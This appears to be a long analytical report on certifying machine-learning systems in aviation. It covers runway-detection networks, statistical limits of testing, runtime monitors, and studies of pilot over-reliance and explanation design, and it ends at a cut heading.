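Most of these questions would be the same if SMART used only programmed rules. The FAA would still need to show that users had been involved, that staff knew the tool's limits and that each review was a real check. The FAA's existing methods cover all of this, and the criticism of SMART so far is mainly about whether the agency has applied them.

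European work covers a similar range of tasks. EASA has partly applied its draft AI guidance to two air traffic examples, one that predicts how fast aircraft will climb or descend and one that helps controllers space arriving aircraft. In November 2025, an EASA presentation published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, listed flow management and conflict detection and resolution as uses of AI in air traffic services. The flow management use resembles SMART. Conflict detection and resolution is closer to the controller's central task, and EASA puts it at Level 2A, where it wants additional human factors guidance.

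IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, has not opposed AI outright, and published a policy statement on introducing it safely while keeping people central to air traffic management. That is a reasonable aim for a conflict adviser, but meeting it would depend on details such as how long a controller has to judge each recommendation. If the adviser gives a recommendation only seconds before a turn is necessary, the controller can still reject it but has little time to decide whether to.

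## How does a learned system fail and change differently from a programmed one?

A conflict adviser that gives controllers too little time to judge its advice is a poor tool, whether engineers programmed or trained it. But training affects how much engineers can learn about the adviser before controllers use it, and how it may change afterwards. These differences are easiest to see in systems that locate runways in camera images, because researchers have built several and published the systems' errors.

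### From requirement to line of code

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a camera to work out an aircraft's position as it approaches a runway. With programmed software, its engineers would write requirements in increasing detail, each level accounting for the one above:

1. The aircraft needs to know its position relative to the runway to a certain accuracy.
2. The camera system must therefore locate the runway's four corners in each image to within, say, one pixel.
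3. The software must find long, straight boundaries between light and dark areas, pair those that converge as runway edges do, and mark where they meet the runway's ends.
4. One line of code compares the brightness of neighbouring pixels with a threshold.

Reviewers can follow these links from the requirements to the code to check that every requirement is fulfilled, and from the code back to the requirements to find lines that serve none and might do something nobody wanted. Engineers also write tests from the requirements and record which lines the tests run. If a line never runs, the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

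*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) attributes aviation's safety record to this habit of specifying and understanding every step. The habit does not guarantee good requirements. For example, MCAS pushed the nose down on the 737 MAX much as its designers had specified.

### Where the chain breaks

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a neural network for the same job. For each corner of the runway, the network scores every part of the image, and the average of the positions, weighted by those scores, gives the corner's coordinates. A conventional calculation then uses the four corners and the runway's known dimensions to find the aircraft's position. During training, a computer compared the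 network's answers with the true corners in about 10,000 images and adjusted the network's numbers to reduce the error.

The first two requirements in the list still apply to this system, but the third has no counterpart, because nobody wrote down how to find a corner. In the FAA's account, the trained network takes the place of the detailed requirements. One of its numbers might be 0.0412, and no engineer could say which requirement that number serves or what would go wrong if it were 0.05. Engineers can still trace the code that does the multiplying and adding, but only as far as the network's definition. Recording which lines of code the tests run also becomes much less informative, because almost every image goes through the same calculations. One test could cover nearly all the code and reveal very little about the network's behaviour.

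The break matters less when engineers already have the right answers. The collision avoidance system ACAS X looks up its advice in precalculated tables that are hard to fit on current aircraft computers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes work on compressing the tables into neural networks. The compression loses some information, but engineers can compare the networks with the original tables. Researchers have also proposed a hybrid design, called Safety Net, to keep the advice correct. Engineers can't make the same comparison for a network that interprets camera images of runways, because no table covers every image the camera might take.

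EASA replaces the missing links with "learning assurance", which moves much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training process. Engineers define the conditions in which the network must work, check that the training images represent them, and test the network on images it was not trained on. A requirement such as "in clear daylight, between 280 and 6,000 metres from the runway" determines which images the engineers collect. Learning assurance can show that the data were suitable, but not what the network learned from them.

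Industry has not finished its own standard. In August 2025, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which have a joint committee on the subject, aimed to publish guidelines for machine learning in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

### Dependence on the training data

For *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) produced about 110,000 images of approaches to 260 airports, using three sources of satellite imagery and two flight simulators. They trained the same kind of runway detector on different selections of these images. They reserved about half the airports for testing, so a detector could not succeed by memorising airports.

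The detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on new X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other source. It had apparently adapted to the way X-Plane draws runways. The detector trained on all five sources did best on average. A manufacturer that trained and tested only with X-Plane would have seen good results and missed the problem.

Programmed systems depend on data too. An engineer who sets a brightness threshold using sunny photographs may produce software that fails at dusk. Another engineer can predict that failure by reading the threshold, but nobody can tell from a network's weights that it works only on X-Plane runways. Dependence on data can also affect people unequally, as in the FAA's example of a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than others because its training data is biased.

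### Errors outside the tested conditions

*LARD 2.0* shows what happens near another boundary, the edge of the corridor that Bougacha and colleagues defined for an aircraft approaching a runway. They trained one detector to report a runway only if the aircraft was inside that runway's corridor. In testing, it still found more than half of the 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was just outside the corridor. A detector trained to report those runways as well found over 95% of them. The images show good weather, so they provide no evidence about the airport recogniser's problem with snow.

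The first detector was not supposed to report the runways it missed, so those misses were not really mistakes. They are more useful as a warning that a network's behaviour may not change at a limit engineers write into its specification. The network may keep producing answers well beyond the conditions in which anyone has checked them. If the limit matters, a conventional program has to enforce it.

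Programmed software can also fail in conditions its designers did not plan for. On Air France 447, a rule rejected readings from the wing sensors below 60 knots, which could silence the stall warning in a deep stall. Investigators could read that rule and work out exactly when it would apply.

### Confident errors with no fault signal

The network that Valentin and colleagues trained in 2025 estimates the position of each corner and how uncertain that position is. On images similar to its training data, the uncertainty estimates matched the actual errors fairly well, although they needed to be about 20% wider. The researchers warn that on unfamiliar images the network may be severely wrong while reporting high confidence. Because the same network produces both estimates, an image that makes the position wrong can also make the uncertainty wrong.

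In one example, the network estimated that the far end of a runway was 184 metres closer than it was. No camera, cable or computer had failed, so ordinary fault detection would not have caught the error.

Programmed systems make errors of this kind when they receive false information. A landing calculation with the wrong runway length gives a precise but wrong answer, and MCAS acted on a false sensor reading without signaling any uncertainty. Designers could have checked the bad input in those cases, for instance by comparing two sensors, but a network can be wrong even when every input is accurate.

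### Failures that analysis cannot list

In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what the consequences would be. For the camera system, they would list a dirty lens, a frozen image and a loose connector. If the corner-finder were programmed, they could also learn from its rules that it might identify a brightly lit taxiway as a runway.

When a network gives a wrong answer, no part has broken, so engineers cannot find the error by checking the parts. The FAA considers the largest challenge for AI to be assuring that a system does nothing harmful beyond its intended function. The agency planned for research to catalogue the unexpected behaviour of learned systems by the end of 2025.

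Engineers can still list the effects. The camera system could place the runway too near, too far or to one side, or miss it. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out that an error in finding the runway carries through to the later stages of landing guidance. In a safety assessment, engineers can plan for each of these effects without knowing the cause. But they don't have a list of the circumstances that produce the effects, so they lack a good basis for estimating how often they will occur.

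Conventional assurance does not find every error either. AirPro News' *Boeing 737 MAX Navigation Glitch Delays Fix Until 2028* (2026) reported an anomaly in the aircraft's navigation software that came to light in 2024. Comoglio's *FAA Clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 Certification After FMS Review* (2026) reported that the FAA later decided it was not a safety risk. But once engineers find a faulty line of code, they can usually work out when it will cause trouble and correct it, whereas a network has no faulty line to find.

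### Small changes of input

From several kilometres away, a runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image. Valentin and colleagues (2026) note that an error of more than two pixels can then move the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of approach. This results from geometry, so a programmed corner-finder using the same camera would have the same problem.

A slight change in an image may also cause a large change in a network's answer. Since 2013, researchers have repeatedly made image-recognition networks give wrong answers by altering photographs in ways too small for people to notice. They searched for those alterations deliberately, so the experiments do not measure how often haze or camera noise would have the same effect.

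A programmed rule's output can also change abruptly. The A330's computers accepted the wing sensor's reading at 61 knots but not at 59. That change occurs at a known speed, while a network might have many abrupt changes at inputs nobody has tested.

This sensitivity is different from randomness, because the same version of the runway network should give the same answer to the same image every time. Engineers can therefore reproduce an error if they have kept the image. The FAA classifies learned AI as fixed and deterministic, which fits this network better than the description of AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic" on EUROCAE's page for its AI working group.

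### Language models

Language models are a partial exception. They generate text piece by piece, usually choosing somewhat at random among likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can remove most of this randomness, but rewording a question may still change the answer.

Their errors are also fluent. In 2023, a US judge fined two lawyers in a case against the airline Avianca for citing court decisions that did not exist. The citations came from ChatGPT and looked much like real ones. Models have improved greatly since then, but a false answer can still read like a true one. The FAA warns of "spurious or hallucinatory material" from models that might help write or check aviation software. It gives no error rate, and notes that people make mistakes in this work too.

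A programmed system can also present false information in its normal format. If an airport database lists a closed runway as open, the entry will look normal to every pilot who checks it. But they will all see the same error, which someone can correct, and the database will not describe a runway that nobody entered.

### How much testing would be enough?

If engineers cannot read a network's rules, they might hope to test it until they are satisfied. The arithmetic that applied to the diversion assistant's 12 crews shows how far this can take them. Suppose the network has the same chance *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

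(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

To support a claim that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 trials, engineers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and they need about 470,000 trials. Valentin and colleagues (2025) used 1,261 images for validation. Even if none of those had produced a serious error, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would have been about 0.24%, or 1 in 420.

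For airliners, the industry aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. The same is true of programmed software, so manufacturers also rely on the chain of requirements and reviews to show that it is safe. When that chain breaks, testing can't provide the missing evidence.

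*Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation (Neogi, 2024), compares testing machine learning components with testing physical parts. An engineer who has tested a beam under several loads can draw conclusions about the loads in between, because physical behaviour is usually continuous. A few tests of a machine learning component do not support conclusions about all untested conditions. Neogi adapted this argument from a 2007 report on dependable software in general, so it describes a difference of degree between learned and programmed systems.

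### When the trials do not match operations

The 3/*n* rule also assumes the trials are independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second would produce 300,000 in less than three hours. At a minute or two per approach, these would come from only about a hundred landings, and most images would be almost identical to the previous one. The 110,000 images in *LARD 2.0* show fewer than 1,000 runways. If errors depend mainly on the runway and its surroundings, the effective number of trials is closer to 1,000, and the best possible bound is about 0.3% instead of 0.003%.

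The tests must also represent the conditions in which pilots will use the system. Suppose the airport recogniser identifies the right airport on all of 300,000 test approaches, but only 30 of them have snow on the ground. The overall bound on its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, but the bound for snow is 3/30, or 10%. If an airline uses the recogniser in a region where half of all winter approaches are over snow, the winter failure rate could be as high as 5%, which is 5,000 times the overall bound. If the tests had included no snow, they would provide no bound on the failure rate over snow.

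Simulation makes it easy to run more trials, but the X-Plane result shows why a large number of simulated images is not enough if they leave out relevant conditions. Engineers therefore need to report results separately for snow, darkness and other conditions that might matter, though they can do this only for conditions someone has thought of.

### Changes after approval

When engineers correct one line of a program, the links between code and requirements help them find the functions that might be affected and decide what to retest. Retraining a network can change most of its parameters at once, so engineers have no reliable way to tell which of the 300,000 trials they can skip for the new version.

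Manufacturers can compare the two versions on a saved set of tests, as the diversion assistant's manufacturer could. But if they keep retraining until the network passes, the set effectively becomes training data and no longer gives an independent result. The FAA accepts that assuring each version will limit how often manufacturers can release updates, and it wants methods that match the effort to the revision. Neogi considers this pace of change the main difference between AI and other software and hardware.

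A system that stays fixed can also become less accurate when its surroundings change. An airport might install new lighting, or an airline might fit a camera that records colours differently. Engineers call this drift, and EASA (2026) included it among the problems regulators should ask about after a system enters service. Drift affects conventional data as well. Bougacha and colleagues found that an open database of runway corners was typically wrong by a few metres, and sometimes by more after an airport repainted its markings. When a learned system meets new conditions, the FAA would use the same continuing safety programme as for any other equipment. That seems reasonable, provided somebody notices that the conditions have changed.

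### What monitoring can detect

Several safeguards can limit the harm from errors that engineers did not find before approval. Each detects different problems.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check that conditions are within the approved range | Darkness, excessive distance, a blocked lens | An unusual scene within the range |
| Check that the answer is physically possible | Corners that fit no possible view of the runway | Errors that move all the corners together |
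| Check of the network's internal values | An image in which few runway features register | A familiar feature in the wrong place |
| Comparison with another source, such as satellite navigation | A disagreement between the two | An error that both share |
| Analysis of recorded flights | Drift and recurring errors | The first serious error, until it has happened |

To check whether the network's output is physically possible, Valentin and colleagues adapted a method that aircraft already use to find faulty satellite signals. The program finds the aircraft position that best fits the four runway corners the network located, calculates where the corners should appear from that position, and measures the difference. When the far end of the runway is 184 metres too close, no position fits all four corners and the difference is large. They introduced this error into their validation images, and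 the check clearly separated the faulty results from the normal ones. They tested only this kind of error, and if all four corners shift in step, a wrong position can fit them perfectly and the check will pass it. The check also relies on the network's estimates of uncertainty, and if those are too small, it may raise so many false alarms that the system becomes unusable.

Valentin and colleagues (2026) broke down the internal values of another runway network into 512 recurring patterns. They separated patterns related to the runway, such as edges and markings, from those related to appearance, such as haze and colour. The network's answers depended almost entirely on the runway patterns, which is some evidence that it had learned relevant features. The researchers then used 34 of the patterns to build a monitor that recognises images the network cannot handle. Given one image the network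 can handle and one it cannot, the monitor would rank them correctly about 96% of the time. This partly repairs the broken chain, but the test images were artificial, and the researchers accept that such a network still cannot be fully explained.

When a monitor finds a problem, it can switch to a simpler backup. The FAA asks why the manufacturer does not use the backup all the time if it is guaranteed to be safe. One good answer is that the backup does less. It might only tell the pilot to abandon the landing, which is safe in most cases, but an airline could not operate with that function alone.

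In EASA's guidance, the purpose of recording is to monitor the system's safety in service and to help investigate accidents. To reproduce an error in the runway network, investigators would need the original image, the exact version of the network and the position it calculated. Images take up a lot of space, and Neogi asks what the minimum record would be and how to compress it. Recording also achieves little unless somebody checks the results for accuracy, for example by comparing the network's positions with satellite data after each flight.

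### Learning AI

All of this assumes that the network stays fixed between updates. Suppose instead that the runway system adjusted itself after every landing. The tests before approval would describe only the original version. Two aircraft of the same type would gradually behave differently, and investigators would need to know the state of the network at the moment of an accident. A winter of unusual landings could also make the system worse at ordinary ones. The FAA warns of this kind of deterioration, noting that a system may learn something inaccurate, or something true only in a few situations.

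Some programmed systems adapt in service too. A flight control program may change how strongly it responds as the aircraft's speed changes, but it does so by a formula, and engineers can calculate the limits. For AI that keeps learning in service, engineers would have to show that anything it might learn is safe. They could restrict what it can change, or hold back each change until it passes a set of tests. The second approach would make it much like AI that doesn't learn in service but is updated very often.

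The FAA expects its existing performance rules to be adequate for learned AI, but says learning AI may need new regulations, such as requirements for continuous performance monitoring or repeated certification. In 2024, it thought internationally agreed methods for the most safety-critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years. It gave no date for usable methods for learning AI and said more research was needed before focused work could begin.

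In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning, a training technique in which a system improves by trial and error. A manufacturer can finish this training before approval and freeze the trained system, so guidance on the technique does not by itself settle how to approve a system that keeps learning in flight.

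## Are the operator's problems with AI new or old?

Pilots and controllers work with what a system displays and does, not with its code or neural network. The differences between learned and programmed systems therefore matter to them only when those differences change what they can predict, notice or check. Human factors specialists disagree about how often that happens.

### The case for continuity

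In *Enough Fluff*, William Kaliardos (2022) argued that AI leaves most human factors principles unchanged. He worked in the FAA's NextGen office, which was modernising US air traffic management, but the views were his own, not the agency's. The FAA's roadmap took a similar position two years later.

Kaliardos bases his argument on the concept of operationally relevant behaviour from section 25.1302. Someone dictating a message to a phone notices how fast and accurate the transcription is, but doesn't need to know whether AI produced it. Kaliardos thinks new functions create the need for human factors work, whatever technique performs them. By this reasoning, evaluators should study the diversion assistant because it changes how pilots choose an airport, and they should study a conventionally programmed version just as closely.

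He accepts that machine learning changes the designer's job from writing rules to choosing data. But he argues that this creates no new requirements about bias, ethics or responsibility, which can matter for any automation that takes over human decisions. Trust and reliance are also old subjects. In his view, an operator's trust depends largely on how well the system performs and what its display shows, and much less on the type of algorithm.

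Kaliardos tested this on a report from the US National Academies, *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which sets out four conditions for people and AI to work better together than either would alone. People must be able to understand and predict the AI system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions using its output, and control it in time. Kaliardos deleted "AI" from each condition and asked whether the missing word was "AI" or "automation", and either word fits all four. He recommended that researchers keep the word "automation" unless AI raises a specific issue for the people who use it.

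The linguist Emily Bender has proposed the same substitution for public debate. In a passage posted by Willison (2023), she argues that using the word "automation" helps people ask clearer questions, such as what is being automated, how well it works and which existing regulations apply.

Kaliardos allows one exception, explainability, which is the ability to explain how or why a system produced a result. Operators sometimes need the reasons behind a recommendation, but a neural network may be unable to provide them because it contains no explicit rules that designers could display. He compares this with human experts, who often cannot put their own judgement into rules. The phrase "such as explainability" in his recommendation leaves room for other exceptions. He also assumes that the AI stays fixed in service, so his argument does not cover AI that keeps learning.

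### The case that AI is different

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the largest professional association in the field, makes the opposing case in its *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*. The society focuses on the operator's mental model, the picture of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do.

It argues that machine learning undermines this picture. Developers may not know where gaps in the training data have made a system unreliable, and the users who are supposed to step in when it is wrong are even less likely to know. Users also tend to start from the system's recommendation and interpret other information in that light, so an undetected error in the advice can distort the check that should catch it. A software update can also change behaviour that operators have learned to expect.

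The society draws on the National Academies' report and on the work of Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force. Her *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) updates Bainbridge's argument. She holds that the old warnings still apply and that AI adds to them, because people find it harder to understand an AI system and recognise its limits. Her position is compatible with much of what Kaliardos says, and they differ mainly on how much AI adds.

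*Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry* (Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok, 2026) goes further and argues that AI challenges the assumption that operators can form stable mental models, because its outputs are probabilistic and adapt to context. The evidence comes from documents and interviews at Turkish Airlines, mostly about ground work such as dispatch and crew scheduling. Staff said AI tools took more effort to interpret and check. The study did not measure performance or compare the tools with conventional software, so it cannot show that AI caused the extra effort. The argument also applies poorly to a fixed, deterministic network like the runway detector.

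### Where both arguments go too far

Kaliardos's word test can show that a requirement applies to both AI and other automation, but not that it is equally easy to meet for both. For example, the requirement that pilots be able to see the runway applies on a clear day and in fog, but it is harder to meet in fog.

The test is more useful when applied to statements about how a manufacturer meets a requirement, such as "The manual can list the conditions in which the system gives wrong answers". This statement is largely true of an airport alert that uses satellite position and a database, but it may be false of the airport recogniser. The same approach helps with the society's main concerns.

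| Concern about AI | Does it apply to programmed systems? | What may still be different |
|---|---|---|
| People follow wrong advice | Yes, as Skitka's students did | Perhaps nothing, if the errors are as frequent and as easy to spot |
| Users do not know its limits | Yes. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual | Boeing knew about MCAS and could have told pilots. The maker of a learned system may not know its limits |
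| Updates change its behaviour | Yes | After retraining, the manufacturer may be unable to say which situations are affected |
| It cannot give its reasons | Sometimes, if the calculation is complicated | Engineers can trace a programmed result, but may only be able to approximate a network's reasons |

In three of the four rows, operators of an AI system are worse off because nobody can tell them something that the maker of a programmed system usually could. This supports the society's argument, but the difference is narrow. Most of the society's recommendations, such as timely alerts, safe fallbacks and tests with representative users, would make just as much sense with "automation" in place of "AI".

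Opacity matters most when an operator has to accept or reject an answer before seeing its results and has little other evidence to judge it by. Pilots cannot interpret the numbers inside the neural autothrottle, but few could have worked through the old control equations either, and the airspeed indicator shows whether the autothrottle is holding the selected speed. The diversion assistant is harder to judge because pilots have to commit to an airport long before they find out whether it was a good choice.

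Pilots seem to worry mostly about familiar problems. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots. Their main concern was that AI would become a burden in situations beyond its abilities, for example by giving alerts that no longer suited a changed plan. They brought up trustworthiness less often, though they wanted the system to explain any advice that differed from their own view. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, also describes the risk of AI as over-reliance. But four interviews are a small sample, and pilots cannot report errors they have never noticed.

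### Pilots and an incomplete recommendation

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested a system much like the diversion assistant. They gave 32 professional pilots from four German airlines one of four versions each. Every version listed nearby airports in a table with their runways, weather and the fuel remaining on arrival, but the versions differed in how they helped pilots use the table.

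Each pilot flew three simulated flights alone. In the last, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system did not take traffic into account, and the versions that gave recommendations put Hanover first. Hanover was a sensible choice at first glance, but it was filling up, and other flights to Hamburg would also divert there. The researchers counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

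| Version | Help during normal flight | Help after the emergency | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | None | Up to three recommended airports, with problems highlighted | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Possible problems at nearby airports highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | As for continuous support | Recommendations and highlights | 3 of 8 |

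The difference between the recommendation group and the baseline is statistically significant (*p* = 0.02 on a one-sided test). The researchers had told every pilot that the system considered only what was in the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it. Most of the recommendation group still did not think of traffic, so knowing this general limitation was evidently not enough. Three pilots in that group ignored the recommendations while forming their own view, and two of them did think of traffic.

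Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the direction in which pilots reason. A pilot who sees a finished recommendation tends to start with that airport and look for objections. With continuous support, the pilot can build a picture of the surrounding airports before anything goes wrong, then reason from the situation to a choice. This explanation is plausible and fits what the pilots said as they worked, but the numbers are too small to show that continuous support is safer than recommendations. If the two were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 6 against 4, in the same direction, about 30% of the time.

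Continuous support also marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, which seven of the eight baseline pilots chose. Several pilots who knew that the runway was safe still found the red hard to ignore. This problem is old, and designers already know to avoid it by using red sparingly.

The effect on decision speed varied by scenario. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three aids decided on average 85 to 119 seconds sooner than the baseline group. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than those with the plain table. Pilots with the combined version were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. They were probably faster because they had already picked out a nearby airport and the system confirmed it. After the Hamburg closure, when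 pilots were under no time pressure, they took about as long with every version.

The researchers wrote the system's scoring function, which added up points for each criterion, and adjusted it by hand rather than using machine learning. The system still produced the over-reliance that people associate with AI. The researchers note that the function had so many criteria that, as with a neural network, it was hard to tell what caused a particular recommendation. The experiment therefore supports Kaliardos's view that such problems come from a system's function and presentation, and the society's point that advice influences the person checking it. In a summary of its approach to AI, EASA similarly accepts that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

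### When a chatbot shares the pilot's mistake

Language models may create a more distinctive problem. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues had 23 pilots, most of them amateurs, fly a simulated light aircraft from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. The aircraft was at its maximum weight, and the 39°C heat reduced its engine power and lift. One group could question a chatbot that was based on Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, and had access to the aircraft's manual. The other had LISA, an aid that compares the flight with past accidents and gives short warnings without being asked.

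| Flight | Succeeded with the chatbot | Succeeded with LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Engine loses some power before takeoff, and the pilot should stop | 0% | 80% |
| Engine works normally, and the pilot must climb over the mountains | 36% | 100% |

On the second flight, only two of the 11 pilots in the chatbot group used it. Both received wrong advice about the wing flaps, and both crashed. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, but this aircraft needed them up in these conditions. The chatbot applied the general rule and confirmed what the pilots already assumed.

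The chatbot's advice was probably one cause among several, since five of the nine pilots who ignored it also crashed. Arnold and colleagues also based the flights on real accidents of the kind LISA was designed to recognise, which gave LISA an advantage. The large difference between the groups is better evidence for brief, unprompted warnings than against AI, especially as LISA uses some machine learning.

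Newer language models are far more capable but still make this kind of error. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. The models omitted steps in some runs and made errors when their general knowledge conflicted with the requirements of a particular aircraft.

Printed manuals and colleagues can also mislead pilots, but a conventional search of the aircraft's manual would have returned the correct flap setting or nothing. A language model can fill the gap with what is usually true, which it learned from text written by people who share pilots' assumptions. Its mistakes may therefore be most convincing when the pilot is already mistaken. This technical difference affects the operator because it makes the chatbot less useful as a second opinion. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, also treats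 the operator's problems as partly old and partly new. It applies aviation's lessons about monitoring, takeover, skill loss and automation bias to AI, then argues that plausible but false output calls for more attention to trust.

These experiments do not compare a learned adviser with a programmed one of equal accuracy. Researchers could adapt the design of *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), in which military cadets and members of the public had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft. Participants received right or wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst. Replacing the "human analyst" label with "conventional software" would show whether the AI label affects reliance. To test the technology itself, researchers would have to vary the pattern of errors. One adviser could fail only in strong crosswinds, and another could fail equally often in conditions that participants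 could not recognise. If people caught both kinds of error equally well, Kaliardos's argument would be much stronger.

### What an explanation has to provide

EASA's concept paper has a group of objectives on Kaliardos's exception. EASA separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from operational explainability, which gives the operator usable and timely information on how an AI system reached its result. An engineer might want to know which parts of an image influenced a network, but a pilot with half an hour of fuel left needs a shorter explanation.

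EASA describes operational explanations by five attributes. For the diversion assistant, they could mean the following:

- *Understandability*: the pilots can read the explanation without misinterpreting it. "Fuel on arrival: 2.1 tonnes, including reserve" is clearer than "fuel score: 0.83".
- *Relevance*: it helps them judge whether the recommendation is appropriate. The required landing distance is relevant, but the number of past diversions in the training data probably is not.
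- *Level of abstraction*: the amount of detail suits the task, the situation and the pilots' expertise. "Unsuitable runway" may be enough in a hurry, with the exact distances available on request.
- *Timeliness*: it arrives when the pilots can use it, which means before they commit to an airport.
- *Validity*: it is correct. If the assistant says that it chose an airport for its weather, the weather must really have been the reason.

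Section 25.1302 already covers most of the first four, so a manufacturer could evaluate them in a simulator with ordinary methods.

Valid explanations are harder to produce for a learned system. With a programmed ranking, engineers can trace the calculation and display the factor that decided it. With a neural network, they may have to use a second method to estimate which inputs mattered, and the estimate can be wrong even when it sounds sensible. A pilot would have no way of noticing the error. The manufacturer could test an explanation by changing the factor given as the reason. If an airport was reportedly rejected because of crosswind, removing the crosswind from the input should improve that airport's ranking. Such tests can expose false explanations but cannot prove that every explanation is true.

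Pilots may not want the algorithm explained in any case. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 17 of the 32 pilots asked exactly what the system had considered, for example whether the flight time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it made a particular recommendation. Clear definitions on the display would answer the more common questions, whether the system was programmed or learned.

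The society also uses "explanation" mainly for the reasons behind a system's output, and "transparency" for live information on how reliable the system is in the current situation. A pilot deciding whether to trust the airport recogniser over snow would benefit more from a warning that the scene is unfamiliar than from a list of the features the network used. The usefulness of that warning depends on how accurately the monitor detects unfamiliar scenes.

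### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

A good explanation should help people accept sound advice and reject bad advice. One that makes all advice more persuasive could make a rare error more dangerous.

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested explanations with 12 airline pilots at NASA. In each of six scenarios, the pilot acted as a ground operator who had to find diversion airports for six aircraft under time pressure. A planning program recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. In some scenarios it also gave the chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55%, and in others it gave both this figure and the reasons for it.

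Trust was highest when pilots saw the reasons for a recommendation, but they also checked less than they did with plain recommendations. Pilots looked at the weather report or approach chart for 62–65% of the plain recommendations, but only 28–44% of those that came with a probability. Adding reasons to the probability made little further difference to checking, which suggests that pilots were mainly responding to the probability.

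Pilots looked into other airports less often only when the program rated a landing as low-risk. They did so 37–38% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when they saw no rating. When the program rated a landing as risky, they looked into other airports about three-quarters of the time, whatever else they saw. This is a sensible way to divide attention among six aircraft if the ratings are right.

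The experiment included no deliberately wrong ratings. The recommended airport was always the best available by the program's own estimates, so pilots lost nothing by checking less. The experiment therefore cannshow whether they would have rejected bad advice. It does suggest that a dangerous landing rated as low-risk would be the hardest error to catch, because pilots would check that rating least. Sadler and colleagues report in their summary that transparency increased agreement with the recommendations, but their statistical test found no significant effect.

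Evidence from other fields is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations encouraged blind trust, even among experts, and one in which they reduced over-reliance under certain conditions. They think showing the system's confidence is more promising, if that confidence matches its accuracy. The society is more optimistic and cites research in which transparency improved results. These findings may be compatible, because explanations can make a wrong answer sound plausible, while people can use a reliable confidence figure to judge when to be careful.

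The Hamburg scenario shows another limit of explanations. The recommendation version showed its criteria and highlighted any that an airport failed or barely met. This explanation was accurate but covered only those criteria, and the problem with Hanover was airport traffic, which was not among them. A line reading "Airport traffic: not considered" might have helped more than further detail about the scoring. Designers can add such a line only for omissions they know about, and omissions are easier to identify when the designers chose the criteria themselves.

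A persuasive explanation can improve pilots' overall performance while making them miss more of the adviser's errors. Suppose an adviser gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Without explanations, pilots accept 80% of both kinds, so they accept 760 right recommendations and reject 10 wrong ones, or 770 correct responses. With explanations, they accept 90% of both kinds, so they accept 855 right recommendations and reject five wrong ones. Their total rises to 860 even though they catch half as many errors. An evaluation of explanations should therefore include planted errors and report separately how often pilots accept right recommendations and how often they reject wrong ones.

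It should also vary the time available. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure did not significantly increase how often automation bias occurred but did make it more severe. People gave the AI's advice more weight when they had to hurry. Over-reliance can also occur without time pressure, as it did at Hanover, where the pilots who overlooked the traffic were in no hurry.

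One remedy is to show the recommendation only after the pilots have made their own choice. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of measure reduced over-reliance in earlier studies, though users dislike it. Several pilots in their own study suggested it, and one compared it to a captain who asks for the first officer's opinion before giving their own, to keep the two opinions independent. This would work when an airport an hour ahead has closed and the pilots have time to decide. In a medical emergency, the delay could matter more than the independence. Pilots who had followed the surrounding airports throughout the flight would also already have their own choice to compare with the recommendation.

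## Is an AI system a tool or a team member?

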